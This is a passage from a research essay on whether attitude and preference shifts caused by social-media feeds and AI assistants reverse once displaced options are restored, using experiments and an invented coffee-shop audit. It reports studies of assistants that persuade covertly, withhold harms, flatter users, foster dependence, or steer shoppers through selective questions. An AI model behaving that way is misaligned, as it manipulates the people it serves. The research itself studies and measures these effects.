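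The limit depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If the algorithm had moved its regular users by only 0.03, a fall of 0.027 would be nearly complete reversion, which the study could not rule out. If years of use had moved them by 0.3, the same fall would reverse less than a tenth of the change.

Seven weeks is also a short time. In the earlier numerical example based on von Weizsäcker's equation, a reader's preference eventually reverts completely, but the reversion ratio after seven weeks is only about 0.12. The X result is compatible with a recovery that slow. It is evidence against a quick return to earlier attitudes, if those attitudes had first shifted by a similar amount.

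Engagement may have behaved differently from political attitudes. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14, and switching it off lowered it by about 0.06, with an interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. That range is consistent with anything from no reversion to a ratio of about 0.85. A company that tracked only engagement could see it fall substantially after switching the algorithm off, while users' political attitudes did not change.

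Averages across individuals can also miss changes in how a whole network is divided. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed and found that it consistently reduced the separation between political camps, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no change in individual polarization. In the model, each user sees posts only from prominent accounts she has already retweeted, so her past choices still shape the feed, much as a follow list does on X.

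X has since changed its ranking, so the size of the effect may be different today. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that X had recently given much more weight to predicted replies when a post came from a friend, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). Bier said the old version had been showing people more posts that attracted angry replies.

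### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the main evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. The content changed a good deal, with more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms and, on Facebook, less uncivil material and more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

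All these users started on the algorithm, so the trial resembles only the switch-off half of the X experiment. An algorithm whose political effects persist after removal would produce the trial's null result, which is often taken as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

The Meta trial is less informative about reversion than its size suggests, because much of what it measured was polarization. On X, switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarization. If the same was true on Facebook, there was no effect on it for restoration to reverse.

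*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) compares the results with predictions that Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, made before seeing them. Eckles expected effects on survey answers of 0.02 standard deviations or less, which would be hard to detect with standard errors of 0.01 or more. One result reached significance in the unweighted sample. The chronological feed lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations (interval 0.008 to 0.061). Eckles had predicted a fall because people would use the platform less and so see less news.

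Participants spent 21% less time on Facebook, a larger drop than the 8% Eckles had guessed. One possible reason is that people who logged in less also posted less, received fewer likes and comments, and so had less reason to return. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) adds that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. An auditor who restores options on one platform may therefore send people to another, where a different algorithm decides what they see. Participants' friends were also still using the algorithmic feed, which could have influenced what those friends posted and shared.

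Another trial in the collaboration, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the algorithm on but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This restored some variety, though Iyer notes that much of the replacement content came from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* removed political advertisements for six weeks, and attitudes did not detectably change there either. Neither trial had a group that had never seen the usual feed, so neither can show how large a shift in attitudes there was to reverse.

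### Leaving a platform and coming back

Deactivating an account takes away the follow list along with the feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may explain why deactivation has sometimes changed political attitudes while switching to a chronological feed has not. They cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. But Meta and its academic partners ran a larger trial in 2020 and estimated effects on polarization close to zero. Deactivation may have lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but that effect did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

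The 2020 trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Researchers paid some users of each platform to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* compares them with controls who stayed off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also found slightly higher well-being, but lower knowledge of the news, among people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election.

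The 2018 trial offers some evidence of what people wanted once they could return, which neither finding shows. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people leave Facebook for four weeks. Once they were free to come back, these participants used Facebook less than the control group did and put a lower money value on access to it.

This trial has the sequence an audit needs if Facebook itself is treated as the missing option. The researchers took Facebook away, returned it and then measured demand, which did not go back to its old level at once. This may be because people had broken a habit, found better ways to spend an evening, or talked themselves out of wanting something they could not have. They also knew exactly what was missing and had agreed to give it up for money, unlike a news reader whose foreign stories disappear without notice.

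In a later trial, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to cut back on social media for a limited time. Participants continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that their demand for it had depended partly on habit formed by recent use. They also cut back substantially when they could set limits on their own future use, which suggests that a lack of self-control had led them to use it more than they wanted.

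### Changing the ranking

Researchers can also change a feed's ranking without replacing the feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 trial on 1,256 X users. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change how often users saw posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale after ten days, and those who saw more felt colder.

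Both groups began on X's normal feed, so the trial avoids the mismatch between starting groups in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. It shows that attitudes can respond to a change in the feed in either direction. But nobody first saw more hostile posts and then fewer, so the warmer group could have been recovering from the normal feed's effects or acquiring a new attitude from the altered one.

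*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. It analysed 9,386 people whose browser extension either left their feed unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

One ranking, Add News, resembles showing people a foreclosed option. It inserted stories on topics that matched a person's interests, from 95 credible and politically varied sources, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations. But people knew no more about the news than the control group, and their reports of good experiences on the platforms fell by 0.068. The researchers suggest that the added stories may have been unpleasant or have displaced posts people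 valued. These results don't show whether participants came to choose news more often when they had an equal choice.

Stray and colleagues describe their effects as sustainable because a platform could run the new ranking indefinitely, which doesn't mean the effects would last after the ranking stopped. The final survey took place in the week before the January 2025 inauguration, while the extension was still active. A survey some months after its removal would have shown whether polarization went back up. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. An auditor who restored foreign stories in one place but left them hidden in another would dilute the effect in the same way.

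YouTube-style recommendations had even weaker effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people watch real YouTube videos on a purpose-built site. Balanced and politically slanted recommendations had limited effects on their policy attitudes. Sessions this short may not shift attitudes enough for an audit to reverse the change.

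### What automated accounts can test

Some researchers use automated accounts in place of people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had such accounts browse both of X's feeds to find out which kinds of content the algorithm amplifies. Each account visited both feeds, so differences between accounts did not affect the comparison. However, what an account does in one feed may update X's model of its preferences and so change what the other feed shows. The same could happen with a news reader who uses a chronological tab in the morning and a personalized one at night.

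Automated accounts work well for testing whether a recommender reverts. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people with partisan tastes, then had the accounts watch moderate videos. YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting the partisan history after about 30 moderate videos, however long that history was. The homepage adjusted more gradually.

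The accounts watched the moderate videos because their instructions required it. A person with the same history might click on none of them, and then nothing would prompt the sidebar to change. The figure of 30 videos measures how quickly the recommender responds after a user's behaviour has changed, not whether the behaviour will change, which is what an audit tests. An agent built on a language model could make more lifelike choices and answer a survey about foreign news, but its answers would come from its training and instructions, not from a year without foreign stories.

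That limitation also makes these accounts useful alongside human participants. An auditor could give an automated account a copy of the news reader's history, have it open foreign and domestic stories equally often, and count the days until its feed matches that of an account that never lost foreign news. If this takes ten days, a test of the reader on the second day would mostly measure her old profile. If her feed narrows again while the automated account's feed stays mixed, her own choices are the likely cause.

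### What each design says about reversion

| Study | Design | Restored option | Outcome | Follow-up | Evidence about reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Chronological users randomly moved to the algorithm or not | None | Attitudes moved 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction | Seven weeks, algorithm still on | Measures a shift only |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Algorithm users randomly moved to the chronological feed or not | Chronological feed with existing follow list | No detectable change in attitudes | Seven weeks after the switch | At most about a quarter, if both starting groups had shifted equally |
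| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm users randomly moved to a chronological feed or not | Chronological feed | Less use, no significant change in key attitudes | Three months after the switch | Original shift unknown |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | Paid deactivation for four weeks | Facebook itself | Lower use and valuation afterwards | After access returned | Demand did not recover at once |
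| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Temporary payments to cut use | Normal use without payment | Lower use continued | After payments ended | Consistent with habit |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down | Feed with fewer hostile posts | Feelings toward the other party moved both ways | Ten days | No one had both treatments in turn |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings against the normal feed | More news or less divisive posts | Polarization fell 0.027 s.d. | Up to about five months, rankings still on | Persistence after removal untested |
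| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Automated accounts switched to moderate videos | Moderate recommendations | Sidebar adjusted in about 30 videos | During continued viewing | Concerns the recommender only |

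## Whether changes caused by assistants last after the assistant is gone

The X experiment could not show whether people's views move back when an algorithm is switched on and then off again. Experiments with assistants come closer to testing this, because several teams surveyed participants again weeks or months after their exposure to the AI ended. But most of those teams did not restore whatever the AI had displaced.

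### What an assistant displaces

A feed influences people mainly by selecting and ordering items. An assistant can also argue a case, draft a person's sentences, recommend a single answer, remember her and keep her company. An auditor has to restore different things depending on which of these the assistant was doing.

| What the assistant does | What the user may lose | How an auditor could restore it |
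|---|---|---|
| Argues for one side | Opposing arguments | Present the other side's case at similar length |
| Drafts text | Ideas and phrasing she would have found herself | Have her write unaided before she sees suggestions |
| Recommends one answer | The alternatives | Show several options and ask what else matters to her |
| Remembers her | Answers that don't fit the stored notes | Switch off or clear the notes |
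| Acts as a companion | Time with other people, or interest in their advice | Arrange conversations with people she would normally confide in |

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. A person can therefore agree with every sentence of a draft and still have missed ideas they might otherwise have considered.

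An assistant can also narrow a recommendation through the questions it asks. In the synthetic shopping test in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the assistant may ask mainly about a feature on which a sponsored product does well. The shopper answers truthfully but never mentions a feature she values more. A recommender that follows her answers can then pick a worse product for her. Showing her more products would not fully fix this, so the auditor should also ask the questions the assistant skipped.

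In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks later, and 60% said they had followed it even when the problem was severe or high-stakes. But people can follow advice without acquiring a new preference. For example, someone who leaves a job on GPT-4o's advice may still wish she had stayed.

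The evidence on chatbot memory is less alarming. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had summaries of the earlier conversations, some had a summary of a questionnaire, and some had neither. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot more than personalization did, but personalization affected how they sought advice and shared information.

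### Opinions after the conversation ends

The longest test of covert persuasion produced very little attitude change that could later reverse. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit the conversation. Their attitudes moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

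Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered basic income in a conversation. When it did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect was so small. Reversion would have been hard to measure anyway, because detecting a shift of 0.034 takes about 13,600 people per arm without a baseline adjustment, and detecting a partial reversal of that shift takes many more.

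The covert effect may have faded within days. It was 0.099 among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. But people who often talk to a chatbot about money may differ from those who don't, which could also explain the gap.

A pilot for the same study did include follow-ups, and it comes closer to testing a foreclosed option. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 people to use an assistant with one of two sets of instructions for about nine days. When social media came up, one version of the assistant covered both its benefits and its harms for mental health. The other argued for the benefits and was told not to volunteer any harms. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject, then removed both sets of instructions and left the assistant in place.

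During the pilot, the one-sided version moved an index of attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations in favour of social media. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, which gives reversion ratios of roughly 0.4 and 0.8. The later ratio is imprecise because the fall from 0.17 to 0.03 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.22, so as little as two fifths of the shift may have gone.

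Among the answers that made up the index, only some changed. Participants who had used the one-sided version remained less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations, for eight weeks, but their support for banning under-16s from social media never detectably changed. Support for a ban is more like a preference than a belief about scientists' views is, so the most durable part of the shift was probably a mistaken or incomplete understanding of the evidence. Reading about the harms that the assistant had left out might correct it.

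Much longer follow-ups show that a small part of a persuasive effect can last for months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, tried to change participants' views on UK policies in text conversations. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

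An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Two studies with shorter follow-up periods found no fading. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued about moral judgements, and *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested one meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong.

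| Experiment | Participants | Dose | Delay | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | 2,504 | About nine days with a one-sided assistant | Three weeks | 58% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | 2,550 | About nine days with a one-sided assistant | About nine weeks | 16% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK adults | One conversation, about nine minutes | One month | 36–42% |
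| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 2,782 | One conversation per issue, median 14 minutes | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 2,782 | One conversation per issue | Five to ten months | 5% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | About 50 | Brief conversation | Two weeks | About 120% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 400 | Reflective dialogue | 14 days | 102% |

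The studies measured different things, so these figures don't form a single decay curve. The two studies that found no fading could also both have missed some. In the humility study, the effect was 0.19 and the interval for the change between the two measurements was about ±0.09, so up to about half of the effect could have disappeared. The moral-judgement study had only about 50 people, too few to rule out some fading.

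An effect can also persist without changing which side people favour. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI about issues such as housing and immigration made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. An auditor who recorded only whether someone supported a policy could miss the drop in confidence.

Persistence also doesn't show that people learned something. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved more when a persuader made more factual claims, and that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Someone who remembers a false statistic for ten months may give the same survey answers as someone who remembers a true one. An auditor would have to check whether the claims in the original conversations were accurate before counting a lasting shift as learning.

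### After a writing or ideas tool is gone

Writing assistants can change users' opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and a survey straight afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted toward that side.

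*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends the result to autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. A writer can learn from a debriefing that the suggestions were biased, but she may still not know which arguments they left out. Both teams measured attitudes soon after the writing, so their results cannot show how long the shift lasts.

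In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed people after removing a tool, but they measured creative work rather than opinions. They randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. Everyone then worked unaided on day 7 and again on day 30.

On the last day with ChatGPT, the students using it scored 25 points higher than the others on the novelty of the uses they suggested for everyday objects. A day later, without it, they scored less than 5 points higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to baseline, but a study of 61 people can't support so strong a conclusion. The remaining gap was close to significance (P = 0.053), and one table lists a significant difference in novelty on day 30, although the text reports none.

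However, the former ChatGPT users' ideas stayed more alike than the control group's. Liu and colleagues scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with higher scores for closer matches. The two groups began at 0.35 and 0.36. A month after the experiment, the former users scored 0.39 and the control group scored 0.33.

An auditor should distinguish opinion, style and skill. The fall in novelty scores concerns skill, or how much of the earlier performance came from the tool. A student can produce fewer original ideas without liking originality any less. The similarity of the answers concerns style, which may reflect a taste, a habit or a memory of what ChatGPT suggested. To find out whether a style has become a preference, an auditor could show a writer two unlabeled versions of her own paragraph, one in her old style and one closer to the assistant's, and ask which she would rather send.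 Of these measures, only her choice would belong in a reversion ratio for preferences.

Removing a writing tool also restores part of what it displaced, because the person has to write unaided again. One session may not be enough if she has spent months editing the tool's drafts instead of writing her own, so an auditor might give her several weeks of unaided writing before measuring which style she prefers.

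### Companions, liking and wanting

A companion chatbot can make people want more of it even as they enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, which changed how much warmth, humour, simulated emotion and interest in a bond it showed.

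Liking declined over the course of the conversations. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Wanting increased. Sadness at the end of conversations rose during the month, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly had no effect.

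About 23% of participants showed signs of liking the chatbot less over time while wanting it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants faced losing daily access, so some of the wanting may have been a response to the coming loss. An audit that repeated the questions a month after access ended would help to show whether the wanting lasted.

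Kirk and colleagues measured another 1,506 people a month after a single conversation and found no effect on their interest in AI companionship. One conversation may never have had an effect, so this result doesn't show that an effect faded. The two groups also came from separate trials, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing randomized arms of a single trial.

Human contact is the option most likely to suffer from AI companionship. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 participants either discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users of the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).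 Their preference for advice from friends and family over AI advice also weakened.

Yet they spent no less time with other people. Their friends were still available, so sour grapes is a poor explanation. The statistical analysis suggests that the chatbot changed what people were comparing their friends with, because they felt almost as well understood by it as by the humans in their lives. Restoring human contact in such a case would mean arranging for people to talk with other humans about the problems they had been taking to the chatbot. Ending access to the chatbot would not ensure that those conversations happened.

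People who quit on their own provide weaker evidence about whether changes last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship use predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the 108 had chosen to stop, perhaps because they had made new friends, and more than 60% of participants did not answer the second survey.

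### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts these events.

Some protesters were attached to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 (27%). Other users complained about disrupted work or losing the right to choose. In comments collected for *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user described crying all morning and asked to have the earlier model back.

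Although an option disappeared and then returned, as in an option-restoration audit, that option was the assistant itself, so its return could not show whether GPT-4o had displaced anything else. There was also no comparison group, and people who post protests are not typical users. Anyone who responded to losing GPT-4o by deciding it was never much good had little reason to join a campaign for it. The withdrawal may also have made the model more desirable to those who joined.

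OpenAI could have tested whether customers' preferences had adapted to losing GPT-4o. It could have randomly chosen which paying customers regained the model first, and offered everyone unlabelled answers from both models before and after that group regained access. If customers without access had come to prefer GPT-5's answers, and those who regained GPT-4o had gone back to preferring its answers, that would have been evidence of adaptation. Frequent use of GPT-4o after its return would be weaker evidence, because people may just have been returning to a familiar routine.

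### Decay and restoration

Decay is the fading of a shift after the influence stops. Restoration means bringing back the arguments, alternatives or human contact that the assistant had displaced. Nearly all the follow-ups above measure only decay. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, the AI stopped arguing, but the researchers did not then present the opposing case.

British people hear about British policies all the time, so in ten months many participants must have met arguments against the position they had moved toward. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 may therefore reflect an unknown amount of restoration as well as forgetting. The pilot by Velez and colleagues has a similar problem. After the researchers removed the one-sided instructions, the assistant could mention the harms of social media again, but participants had to raise the subject, and no group kept the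 one-sided version for comparison.

Removing the assistant and restoring the lost options can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the news reader's assistant spends a month arguing that foreign reporting is a waste of time, and she comes to agree. If her opinion fades after the assistant stops, she may only have forgotten its arguments. If it lasts, an hour with the best foreign reporting might still change her mind, but a study that only removed the assistant wouldn't test this.

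### A specimen audit of product advice

Product advice would be a good subject for a first audit of an AI assistant, because the stakes are low and people can receive the products they choose. Suppose an online shop sells coffee from large brands and small roasters. The auditor recruits customers who buy both and tells them that the assistant's suggestions may change during the study. The auditor could build the shop by adapting the controlled shopping task in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which mirrors key features of online retail.

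For the first four weeks, everyone orders through an assistant that suggests coffee from the whole range. The auditor then picks three quarters of the customers at random and gives them a narrowed version for eight weeks. This version asks about price and strength, where the large brands do well, but never about freshness or origin, and it suggests only large brands. At the end of week 12, the auditor randomly divides these customers into three arms. The last two columns contain invented results from a test in which each customer chooses between a large brand and a small roaster 100 times.

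| Arm | Weeks 5–12 | Weeks 13–20 | Small roaster chosen, week 12 | Small roaster chosen, week 20 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full range | Assistant suggests all coffees | No assistant, shop lists all coffees | 50 | 50 |
| Narrowed throughout | Assistant suggests large brands | No change | 38 | 38 |
| Assistant removed | Assistant suggests large brands | No assistant, shop lists large brands | 38 | 41 |
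| Option restored | Assistant suggests large brands | No assistant, shop lists all coffees | 38 | 47 |

The narrowed assistant caused a shift of 12 points. Removing it without restoring the small roasters reversed 3 of those points, which is decay. Restoring the roasters as well reversed another 6, and the last 3 remained. The reversion ratio is therefore 0.75, of which decay accounts for 0.25 and restoration for 0.5. The full-range arm also loses its assistant in week 13, so by the end it differs from the restored arm only in its history.

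To restore the small roasters, the shop should place them next to the large brands, show every coffee's freshness and origin, and delete any "buy again" suggestions left over from the narrowed period. The auditor should check that customers notice the roasters and ask them what coffee they have bought elsewhere, since a café or supermarket could restore the option without the auditor's knowledge.

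In the test pairs, the two coffees should have the same price and strength, and each customer should receive a bag from one of her choices, picked at random. The auditor would run the test in weeks 4, 12, 14, 16 and 20. In the final week, customers would also taste coffees from unlabelled sachets. If those who stayed with large brands still prefer these coffees without the label, they have probably acquired a taste for them. If they prefer them only with the label, familiarity or habit is a more likely explanation.

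The number of participants needed depends on the size of the original shift. If the narrowed assistant moves choices by 0.3 standard deviations, detecting a restoration effect half that size takes about 700 people per arm, or about 360 if starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final ones. Velez and colleagues got final answers from 81% of participants after eight weeks, and an audit twice as long would probably lose more. To keep 700 people per arm after a quarter drop out, the auditor would need to start with about 1,900 customers. If the shift at week 12 is as small as the one from covert persuasion, the auditor should report that and stop.

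## Using audit results to penalize preference change

The coffee audit would detect the assistant's effect on customers' tastes only after it had happened. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that designers should predict such changes before releasing a recommender, and train it to avoid them. Their method does not restore any options, but it relies on a model of how preferences change, and an audit could check that model. It also suggests the bolder step of training a system on the audit's results.

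### From logged choices to a penalty

The method uses a platform's records of the slates it showed users and what they picked. These records do not contain preferences, so the researchers assume that people choose according to the logit choice model. They train a neural network on users' histories. At each step, the network estimates a user's next preferences, and the choice model uses the estimate to predict what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network to improve these predictions, so it learns how preferences tend to change without a hand-written rule.

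The designers can then simulate a recommender that no user has used. The new recommender produces a slate of items, the network predicts which one the user will pick, that pick is added to the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures for the user.

A variant of the method estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. This matters when the existing recommender has already shifted people's preferences, because a forecast made today would start from the shifted ones.

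Carroll and colleagues compare the simulated preferences with "safe" shifts, which are changes they have some reason to trust. They use two baselines:

- Initial preferences: the user keeps the preferences she started with.
- Random recommender: her preferences change as they would if the recommender chose slates at random, which is the researchers' stand-in for natural preference shift.

The distance from either baseline is

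D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ describes the item a user picks at step t, uₜ represents her preferences at that step under the new recommender, and vₜ represents the preferences she would have at that step under the baseline. Each is a list of numbers. The dot multiplies matching numbers from two lists and adds the results, which gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. E averages over the simulated futures, and Σ sums over the steps.

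Suppose the news reader now gives foreign stories a weight of 0.2 and domestic ones 0.9, while her baseline weights are 0.6 for each. Each story she picks adds its current value to her minus its baseline value to D. A purely domestic story adds 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and a purely foreign one adds 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. D can therefore be negative, unlike an ordinary distance, and a recommender can lower it by changing what she picks without changing her preferences.

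The penalized objective is

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(initial) − ν₂D(random)

The first term is long-run engagement, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of each penalty. The researchers used one third for both, which makes the objective the average of three scores. The scores measure the value of the same picks under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have with a random recommender.

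### What the simulation found

The simulation represents preferences and content as directions on a circle, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Users started near 130°. Their choices were most predictable around 80° and especially 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved toward either direction. When shown random slates, users drifted mostly toward 80°. Without a penalty, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize total reward over time, drove them toward 270°.

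| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

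The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by about 30%. Training had maximized that same sum, so the improvement shows that the penalty can steer a recommender, but not that the sum measures what is good for people. Among the recommenders that planned only one step ahead, the penalized one did better in every column, including engagement.

These results came from training with direct access to the simulated users. A real company would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the learned network. In a test of this approach, the network still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalized one's scores. It estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Judged by the random-recommender baseline, the unpenalized recommender's picks scored −1.83, but the network estimated +1.48.

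The network also had unusually helpful data. Half the histories came from a recommender that chose at random among slates concentrated on different kinds of content, and the other half from one that showed an even mix 80% of the time. A commercial feed that has stopped showing foreign news offers much less variety.

The assumed choice model is another weak point. Carroll and colleagues still got reasonable estimates with a moderately wrong model, but larger errors made the estimates worse. Poor predictions of users' choices can be a sign of such an error, though different sets of preferences can sometimes lead to the same predictions. The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate, whereas real users can close the app. The researchers had also designed the users so that the recommender would benefit from changing their preferences.

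### What an audit could add

In the logit model, an item missing from the slate does not affect the choice among the others. A network trained on the news reader's clicks in a feed without foreign stories could therefore predict which domestic story she will open but still be badly wrong about what would happen if foreign news returned.

An audit provides the missing observations. In the invented three-arm audit described earlier, the final domestic scores were 52 for unexposed readers, 63 for those with the narrowed feed throughout, and 56 for the restored arm. Suppose the network, trained only on earlier logs, had predicted 52, 63 and 61. It would have predicted the effect of the narrowed feed correctly, but it would have predicted that restoration lowers the score by 2 points instead of 7. The designers could retrain it on data from half the audit's participants and test it on the other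 half. They could also check its preference estimates against participants' choices from the fixed test pairs.

An audit could also measure how far random slates depart from natural change, by adding one arm with a random feed and another with no news app. Suppose the domestic scores just before restoration are as follows:

| Arm | Domestic score | Shift if this arm is the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
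| Narrowed feed | 62 | — |
| Intact feed | 50 | 12 |
| No news app | 51 | 11 |
| Random feed | 44 | 18 |

If having no app is the closest to natural change, the random feed moved readers by 7 points on its own, and a penalty measured from the no-app baseline would count 18 points against the narrowed feed instead of 11. The no-app arm is still an approximation, because those readers would hear news elsewhere, but using it would replace an untested assumption with a measured difference.

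### Distance and reversion

The distance in the penalized objective describes a user's preferences while the recommender is operating, whereas reversion concerns what happens after restoration. The two can rank systems in opposite orders, as these invented results show:

| Feed | Shift before restoration | Shift remaining afterwards | Reversion ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.00 |
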